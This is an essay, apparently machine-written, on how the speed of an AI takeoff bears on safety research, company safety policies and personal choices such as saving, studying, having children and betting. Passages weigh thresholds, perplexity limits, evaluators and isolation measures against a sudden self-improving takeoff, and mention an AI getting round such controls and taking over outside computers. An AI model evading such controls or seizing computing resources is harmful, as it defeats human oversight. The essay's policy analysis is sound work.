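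A commenter in a related discussion gave a simpler example. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a slow takeoff and a 20% chance of a fast one. Strategy A has a 50% chance of working in a slow takeoff and no chance in a fast one, while strategy B has a 5% chance in either. Overall, A has a 40% chance of working and B has a 5% chance, so it would be a mistake to choose B just because it could work in the worst case.

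Cotton-Barratt and Ord told a reader that their conclusion does depend on the odds of success in each case, but that the adjustment should be modest because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is. A modest adjustment seems too small for a takeoff that lasts hours and about right for one that lasts months. A few months is too short to start a new field of research but long enough to use existing methods, so a takeoff of that length is probably the best target for research done now.

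The essay's first conclusion can also have odd results. AI that closely copied the brain would be opaque and hard to control, which is a reason to avoid it. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people should perhaps prefer it, because it might be less able to redesign itself and so might lower the chance of a fast takeoff. Byrnes, by contrast, expects the most sudden takeoff to come from a brain-like learning algorithm. Anyone trying to steer the field towards a slow takeoff therefore needs to know which designs would lead to one, and experts disagree about this.

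There may also be more to gain in the slower scenarios than the second conclusion implies. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* looks at a related question about how long it takes for an intelligence explosion to begin. A longer wait would let existing AI spread through the economy, where it could help governments make better decisions. AI could also spread misinformation and help more people develop biological weapons, but the article concludes that the benefits are larger.

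### What safety researchers are for

Takeoff speed affects the kind of work safety researchers do as well as the problems they study. Buck Shlegeris's *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the relevant research. Their job is then to find technical solutions, as in any other field.

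In a slow takeoff, weaker systems will cause smaller versions of the problems that stronger systems would cause later, and companies will have to solve many of them to sell their products. Shlegeris, for example, once thought that only safety researchers would work on using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, but came to think that companies would obviously try the simple versions anyway. On this view, today's researchers should guess what companies will neglect and work on that.

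One reply was that ordinary technical research is extremely valuable now even if takeoff is certain to be slow, because research takes calendar time as well as labour. If a solution needs ten sequential steps of at least six months each, it will take at least five years however many people work on it. With a three-year takeoff, at least two years of that work would have to be done before takeoff began. Some results are also much more valuable if they come early. If safe AGI were impossible with current methods, a proof of this would be far more useful before companies had spent another five years on those methods.

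People also need time to accept an idea. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics. Another participant answered that concern about bias in machine learning had become widespread in about five years, but caring about a problem is easier than agreeing on how to fix it. AI safety needs something more like the standards for building bridges, which engineers follow routinely.

These replies make the choice less stark. Long projects that adding people can't speed up are worth starting under either kind of takeoff. Work on a particular company's current model is a bet on a slow takeoff, since someone at the company would probably have done it eventually.

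### Policies that wait for a sign

Most AI companies' safety policies use thresholds. A company names an ability in advance, tests for it, and promises extra precautions once a model has it. This limits the burden on companies until there is evidence of danger, and it gives staff something definite to check. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement led the company to add safeguards in November 2026.

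But a threshold protects people only if the company notices in time that it has crossed it and keeps its promise. Anthropic may have been four months late in announcing that it had crossed its threshold for AI-assisted research. That delay might be tolerable in a takeoff that lasts years, but many fast takeoffs would be over in less time.

A company can also change its promise. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a pause by one company might just let a less careful one take the lead. But it also means the policy could lose its strongest response in a close race, when a fast takeoff would be most dangerous.

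Pachocki has proposed thresholds of a different kind. He wants companies to track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Companies usually report the logarithm, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures:

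| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
| --- | --- |
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully in written steps |
| below 0.8 | Do transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Answer mathematical questions that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have easily predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a serious problem for any threshold based on a particular ability, and it supports his proposal that companies stop at an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Companies then wouldn't have to guess the next dangerous ability before setting a limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI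 reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as asking for "a first limit on development" and a concrete list of what companies must achieve before they pass it.

Perplexity scores from different companies may not be comparable, because companies use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. The scores also leave out abilities that a model gains in later stages of training. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief has raised the problem of comparability, and Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should apply. However, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more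 efficiently.

A perplexity limit could stop some takeoffs that give no other warning, because a laboratory can check perplexity during training and end the run at the limit. Pachocki thinks AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027, so checks after training might come too late. But the limit would miss a takeoff driven by better tools around an existing model. It would probably also miss one that came from Byrnes's algorithm, which might not be a text predictor.

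### Policies that need no sign

Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement: careful monitoring, human control, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a month, enforced pauses at certain levels, and bans on some methods. Some of these can operate all the time, whether or not anyone sees a takeoff coming. One reason he gives for wanting them early is that if each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

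The need for real-world testing may slow many uses of AI, but it would do much less to slow AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only some compute. Some people think this need already limits how fast AI can progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

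A legal limit would therefore be needed. Dean Ball, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A limit like that would constrain companies little at present and would start to matter only if progress took off. Suppose regulators capped growth at three points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has been rising by a little over one point a month, so companies could more than double the pace before reaching the cap.

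A speed limit would require a way to measure the speed, and another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, who likes the proposal, admits to having no idea how to do that. The tests would also have to finish before the takeoff does.

A minimum time between rounds of improvement would be easier to enforce. For example, a rule might forbid a company from using a new model for AI research until outsiders had tested it for three months, which would allow only about four rounds a year. If each round doubled efficiency, the gain over a year would be 16-fold, compared with more than 4,000-fold if rounds took a month. The rule would work even if nobody recognised a takeoff. But it would slow companies' research straight away, because they already use each new model in their research as soon as they can. It also wouldn't help if a single round produced the whole jump.

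Security can also work without a warning. A laboratory can cut its research systems off from the internet, protect its models' weights and set a fixed cap on the compute that any AI can use. These measures would have made it much harder for the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story to take over thousands of outside computers. But an AI might become far more capable than the people who designed the measures, so the measures are more likely to delay a takeoff than to end one. They are still worth having even if no takeoff ever happens, because they help guard against stolen weights and misbehaving agents.

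Permanent monitoring means having people in place before anything unusual happens. Outside testing used to be more limited. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outsiders checking the company's claims about its models' abilities and safeguards. An evaluator embedded in the company could notice strange results during a project. Anthropic has pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to do the same.

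On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Evaluators also need the power to stop something, or at least direct contact with someone who has it, because a fast takeoff could be over before anyone reads their report.

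The common objection to any standing limit in the United States is that China would overtake the country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The article concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it, while holding finished models back for longer tests would probably preserve the lead.

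Restricting model releases would preserve more of a lead over competitors than limiting automated research, but it would do almost nothing about a sudden takeoff. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the whole takeoff could happen before the model was due for release. Limits on automated research would apply to the work that drives the takeoff.

| Policy | If a takeoff gives no sign |
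| --- | --- |
| Thresholds for particular abilities | Fails, because nobody knows when to act |
| Perplexity limit | Works if the takeoff depends on better text prediction and someone checks during training |
| Monthly limit on capability growth | Works only if measurement is faster than the takeoff |
| Minimum time between rounds | Slows repeated self-improvement, but can't stop a single large jump |
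| Isolation and compute caps | Works for as long as the AI can't get round them |
| Embedded evaluators | Helps if they can stop the work within hours or days |
| Longer tests before public release | Does little, because the takeoff can happen before release |

Nothing in the table reliably stops the most extreme case, a single training run that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days. Security and compute caps have the best chance, and alignment research might also help if companies already use its results to train their models. For slower takeoffs, the standing policies are much more useful than thresholds, though the two work best together. For example, a company can use a threshold to decide when to tighten an existing cap.

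### Whether a small chance can justify anything

If a takeoff can come without any sign, it seems that no observation could refute the claim that one is near. A critic may reasonably worry that people could use this claim to justify any policy, since even a tiny chance of extinction, multiplied by billions of lives, is a very large expected loss.

The critic is right that the size of the loss alone can't support the claim, but uncertainty doesn't make the chance zero either. Scott Alexander discusses this mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that every particular future is a distant possibility, and that we should therefore go ahead. Alexander responds with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth. People couldn't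 predict what it would do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want and giving each the same 1% chance wouldn't make the danger small either.

Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule fails for a takeoff that could begin at any time. Applying it separately to each of the next ten weeks would give a 99.9% chance of a takeoff within that period. People have to choose a rate for some period and defend it with evidence about hardware, research and past attempts.

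A probability reached in this way can be small without being absurdly small. A 2% chance of a meltdown over ten years, for example, would be far too high for a nuclear power station. Suppose the chance of a disastrous takeoff is also 2%, and that requiring a minimum time between rounds of self-improvement would prevent a quarter of such takeoffs. The requirement would lower the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so it would be worth imposing if the loss from a disaster were more than 200 times the cost of the requirement. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the loss would have to be more than four million times the cost.

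For chances that small, the policy's side effects probably matter more than the takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that publicity about the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build it. A pause might shift research to less careful companies. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a similar chance of causing one, the size of the catastrophe gives no reason to adopt it. A tiny chance of catastrophe therefore can't justify every policy that might prevent it. Cheap measures with other benefits, such as better security, are much easier to defend than a permanent ban on AI research.

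The claim that a takeoff could come without warning is also easier to test than it looks. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually rely on beliefs that researchers can test, about how long a round of improvement takes, how much unused potential existing hardware has, or whether small experiments predict what large models will do. For instance, if useful experiments turned out to need models close to the largest size, a takeoff over a weekend would be much less likely. Someone who wants a government to spend billions on the risk should be able to say which results would lower their estimate of it, and by roughly how much.

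## What it implies for personal decisions

Critics of people who worry about a sudden takeoff often point to how those people live. Their charge of inconsistency goes like this:

1. Someone who thought a takeoff could come tomorrow wouldn't pay into a pension or start a long degree.
2. Many people who say a takeoff could come tomorrow do both.
3. So they don't really believe it.

The first step treats a possibility as an expectation. Someone who puts the chance of a takeoff at 2% a year thinks one could come tomorrow, but the chance on any one day is far too small to justify emptying a pension. Someone who put the daily chance at 1% would have good reason to empty theirs, and the accusation would be fair if they were still saving for old age. Mowshowitz's *AI*, a 2023 post of practical advice for worried people, notes that emptying a pension in the United States takes about a week and costs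 10% of the money plus tax.

There is some evidence that people who expect a shorter life plan differently. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) describe a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Another study looked at people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But they had a diagnosis, which is very different from believing that something might happen in any given year.

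Mowshowitz also repeats a story about RAND, the research organisation that planned American nuclear strategy. Its employees supposedly didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to die in a nuclear war. A reader who searched for a source couldn't find one.

### Saving for old age

If the chance of a takeoff is a constant 2% a year, ordinary life has about a 55% chance of lasting another 30 years. At 5% a year, the chance is about 21%. For a saver, this risk works like a higher discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future money. Suppose savings earn 4% a year after inflation, and a takeoff would make them worthless. With a 5% yearly chance of a takeoff, the expected value of a saved dollar shrinks by 1.2% a year (1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988).

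That seems to be a reason to stop saving, but a dollar matters much more to someone who has very few of them. Imagine a person with $100,000 to divide between life now and life in 30 years, who values each doubling of spending equally in both periods. If *p* is the chance that ordinary life lasts, the best share to save is *p*/(1 + *p*):

| Yearly chance of a takeoff | Chance that ordinary life lasts 30 years | Average yearly growth of savings that earn 4% | Best amount to save |
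| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 4.0% | $50,000 |
| 0.5% | 86% | 3.5% | $46,000 |
| 2% | 55% | 1.9% | $35,000 |
| 5% | 21% | −1.2% | $18,000 |
| 10% | 4% | −6.4% | $4,000 |

At 5%, this person should save much less than they otherwise would, but still a substantial amount, because a one-in-five chance of being old and penniless is serious. The size of the cut depends on how much they fear poverty. If doubling their spending made an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them, instead of half as much, a 5% chance would lower the best amount to save from $36,000 to $20,000.

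The table also leaves out the money people need sooner. Even if the risk is 5% a year, ordinary life has a 77% chance of lasting five more years, so a reserve in case of unemployment keeps most of its value. Savers also don't have to commit to a 30-year plan now, because they can save more or less next year if they change their minds about the risk.

The same arithmetic applies to a long degree. Suppose a student can train for three years or for six, and will retire 41 years from now either way. To be worth the lost time, the longer course has to make each working year about 9% better if there is no risk of a takeoff, and about 20% better if there is a 5% chance of one each year. This would rule out some degrees, but a medical student could reasonably continue.

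### What money would be worth afterwards

Savings would be worthless after a takeoff that killed everyone, and nearly worthless after one that made everyone rich, because a few thousand dollars hardly matter to someone who already has plenty. But a takeoff could also leave property rights intact while destroying most people's wages, and then savings could matter more than ever. If one takeoff in ten left savings as useful as they are in ordinary life, the best amount to save at a 5% yearly chance of takeoff would rise from $18,000 to about $23,000.

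Some people think the gains could be far larger. In an online discussion, one participant imagined $1,000 growing to a trillion dollars by 2050 and buying part of a galaxy. On that view, hardly anything on sale today is worth the money. Another participant replied that this would require an oddly exact concentration of power, in which the winners permanently shut billions of people out of the future but never find a way to take the assets of someone who put $7,500 into Nvidia instead of spending it on a trip to Italy.

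That reply is persuasive about galaxies but less so about the first few years after a takeoff, when a modest sum might pay the rent until governments worked out what to do.

### Whether preparation would help

*Importance of knowing about AI takeoff*, a short page on Issa Rice's personal wiki (Issawiki), argues that people can probably do nothing to protect themselves in a sudden takeoff. Money and time set aside for self-protection would then be better spent on altruistic work, such as helping with AI alignment, or on enjoying life now. In a gradual takeoff, what Rice calls "AI prepping" becomes more valuable.

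One machine learning engineer describes how he prepared for the radical change he expected within about 15 years. He left a comfortable job to do AI safety research alone for much less money. He also stopped paying into his retirement account, kept his family's passports up to date, and bought a rural home near relatives, with a generator and stores of food and fuel. The house might be very useful if AI disrupted supply chains over several years, but not if a superintelligence appeared over a weekend. The career change could help in both cases, but only if his research succeeded and the people building the dangerous system used it.

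Believing that a takeoff would come without warning is therefore a poor reason to stockpile food. People who stockpile for that reason are in effect preparing for a slower takeoff or a power cut.

Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making AI more capable, which he thinks makes the situation worse. He advises them to consider carefully whether they are fooling themselves. Someone who can't find useful work on the problem is left with Rice's other suggestion, to enjoy life now, though people disagree about how far to take it.

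### Advice that survives being wrong

Mowshowitz thinks it's very likely that AGI would be disastrous if people built it reasonably soon. He still gives mostly conventional advice, telling people to save nearly as much as they otherwise would, have children if they want them, and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. He also advises against choices that would ruin them if the world carried on as normal.

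His reasons are that a normal future may well happen, that being unready for it causes stress long before it arrives, and that other people depend on you to be ready. He also argues that a person who has bet everything on the end of the world will find it hard to admit a mistake.

Someone who borrows money due in 2033, expecting a takeoff first, for example, has to decide what to do if it hasn't happened by then. If they mean to repay the loan, they have to start preparing now, so they have gained very little. If they don't, they risk financial ruin for a few years of extra spending.

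Mowshowitz also doubts that the extra spending would bring much happiness. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, but soon feels empty. He recommends a modest shift instead, such as moving the things you most want to do a little earlier. He bases this on how he thinks he would feel, and concedes that people differ.

An academic who expects AGI within a decade gives more radical advice. He says people in their thirties or younger will usually be better off spending a dollar today than saving it until after 2050. He recommends taking a family trip to Italy now, because it will mean less in a world of abundance and will be impossible if everyone is dead. He also suggests spending more time with elderly relatives, avoiding motorcycles, and keeping offline copies of irreplaceable files.

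Most of his disagreement with Mowshowitz about money comes from their different probability estimates. In 2026 he put the chance of AGI before 2030 above 50%, which is about 16% a year or more. At that rate, by the savings table, it would make sense to keep almost nothing for old age. Savings that earn 4% a year start to shrink on average once the yearly chance of losing their value passes about 3.8%, so anyone who puts the chance lower needs a different reason to take his advice. Even someone who puts it much higher could want a reserve for the next few years, and he recommends emergency savings himself.

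Going to Italy passes Mowshowitz's test easily, since the worst result is a smaller pension. The academic's advice not to rush into having children is harder to defend. He expects medicine in the 2030s to make pregnancy in a woman's forties about as routine as it is now in her thirties. If he's wrong, a woman who followed his advice and waited may not be able to have children.

Some people hesitate to have children because the children might die young. If the chance of a takeoff is 2% a year, a child born today has about a 70% chance of turning 18 before one happens. At 5% a year, the chance is about 40%. A takeoff might go well, so these figures are not the child's chances of survival. Mowshowitz would have children even if the world were going to end, because he would rather exist for a while than never exist. A couple can disagree with him about that without being mistaken about AI, because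 it doesn't depend on the probabilities.

People describe very different choices in discussions of AI risk. A 34-year-old who commented on Mowshowitz's post still saves, but less than before, and has become less likely to have biological children. A university teacher in another discussion thinks there is a high risk of disaster soon but has changed nothing, because they already enjoy teaching and family life. These are volunteers' stories from forums about AI risk, so they don't show what most worried people do. But they do show why behaviour is a poor test of belief, since someone who already likes their life may have very little to change, however worried they are.

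### The costs of false urgency

The engineer also reported sleeping badly and becoming more anxious. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, describes what happens when a whole community lives like this for years. It compares a house on fire with a house sinking into quicksand over several decades. Frightening the people in the burning house may save them, but the people in the sinking house can't stay frightened for that long, and they will end up exhausted as well as trapped.

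The post's author, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, thinks that people concerned about AI have spent about two decades trying to scare others into action. He reports burnout among people whose work seemed to have no effect on the problem. He also describes moral damage, including deceit about what projects were for, contempt for outsiders, and a willingness to let the ends justify the means. He admits to some of this. This is one person's testimony, but the harm he describes is plausible, because someone who thinks there are only months left has little reason to protect their health or reputation.

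Suppose a researcher can either work at a normal pace for five years or sprint, producing 50% more per year for two years and then nothing for the other three because of burnout. With a 5% yearly chance of a takeoff, the steady pace produces about 55% more useful work on average before a takeoff. The sprint is better only if the yearly chance is above about 37%. Sprinting might be reasonable when a particular deadline is close, but a takeoff that could come at any time doesn't set a deadline.

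The post proposes a collective version of a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to a broker to sell if a price falls too far. Under this proposal, the community would stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. The author suspects that some of the fear comes from early emotional trauma that people project onto the world. He accepts that this would be hard to disprove, and that AI could be dangerous regardless of why people fear it.

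The first reply objected to the date. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a 2028 without a takeoff would hardly count against them. Going a few years without a takeoff is weak evidence against a low yearly chance of one. Someone who expected a 5% chance each year would put the chance of two and a half years without a takeoff at 88%, while someone who expected 50% a year would put it at only 18%. The second person should therefore reconsider in 2028, but the first would have little reason to.

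Another commenter thought the proposal had the order backwards, and that people should relax now and work harder as the danger gets closer. That makes sense if people will be able to see the danger coming. If they won't, the best pace is one they can keep up indefinitely.

### Bets as a test of belief

Critics who distrust what people say about takeoff often ask them to bet on it, which can make a vague claim much clearer. One writer gave about 60% odds to explosive growth of the kind described in *AI 2027*. When a critic pressed him to bet, he put the chance of 10% GDP growth by 2029 below 50%. He had allowed a decade or so for the explosive growth, though his original claim sounded as if it was about the next few years.

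Someone who makes an ordinary bet that a takeoff will happen can't enjoy the winnings, because by then they will be dead or so rich that the money doesn't matter. Bets on earlier events avoid this problem, as when Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on AI performance at the mathematics Olympiad. But someone who expects no earlier signs has no such events to bet on.

The sceptic can instead pay in advance, for example by giving the believer $100 today in return for $200 in ten years if there has been no takeoff. If the believer is right, they can spend the $100 while it is still worth something and never have to repay it.

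This bet is a loan at about 7% interest, so it is still an imperfect test. A believer with savings that earn 4% could spend $100 of those instead and be only $148 poorer in ten years, rather than $200. Someone certain of a takeoff should therefore spend their savings first and accept the bet only when those run out, unless they want to make a public point. Accepting the bet is decent evidence of sincerity, but a believer may refuse it just because the interest rate is too high. The sceptic also has to trust the believer to have $200 ready in ten years, even though the believer doesn't expect to be around then.

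### Interest rates as a test of belief

Chow and colleagues look for the beliefs of savers as a whole in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Their argument uses a standard formula from economics:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will die, and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. Sigma (σ) measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time.

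People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. The same is true of people who expect to be rich soon, because they would rather spend more now while they are comparatively poor. Either way there is less money to lend, so interest rates rise. A takeoff would bring death or riches, so Chow and colleagues conclude that expecting one should raise rates, whether it would go well or badly, quickly or slowly.

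The predicted effect is large. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues infer that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong. If markets are wrong, people who recognize the error could borrow at low rates or bet that rates will rise.

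*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument that also covers other prices. If investors expected AGI, shares in companies it could replace should be cheap and shares in companies that supply it expensive. If they expected it to end badly, the price of enjoyable things might rise as people hurried to spend their money.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* disputes that interest rates show what informed people believe. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect what investors know. In the paper's example, a machine will pay $100 the day after a takeoff. Its last owner before the takeoff gets nothing of value, so nobody should want to buy it the day before or, by the same reasoning, any earlier. Well-informed investors would therefore just spend a little more on themselves. That wouldn't move interest rates,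 because tens of millions of people would have to save less to have a noticeable effect. On this account, interest rates reflect what ordinary well-off savers expect more than what experts know.

An investor could still profit if rates rose for some time before the takeoff, but that requires other people to become worried first. Someone who expects a takeoff without warning has no reason to expect this. So the reply is strongest for a takeoff without warning, which is the kind critics want to use the market to test.

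A commenter named Carl answered that people who expect rapid progress in AI don't have to bet on interest rates. They can buy shares in AI companies, and many had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. He added that these investors take seriously the possibility that property will still matter after AGI. In his experience, most investors with large sums didn't expect AGI soon. This supports Chow and colleagues' reading of what investors believed, but not their reason for trusting the market.

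Share prices are also hard to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that a chipmaker's high share price can reflect only hopes that AI will go well, since shares would be worth nothing if everyone died. Even good AI might lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A commenter on that article argued that share prices are still the better guide, because financial firms pay analysts to find undervalued companies, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide whether to go on holiday.

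The formula also isn't precise enough to test a small hazard rate. Without AI, it predicts a real rate of 3%, nearly twice the 1.6% that Chow and colleagues report. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise the prediction to about 5%, and adding 10% would raise it to about 13%. Low rates are good evidence that most savers in 2022 didn't expect disaster at anything like 10% a year, but we can't tell from them whether those savers thought the chance was 2% or zero. A young person deciding how much to put into a pension needs to know which is closer to the truth.
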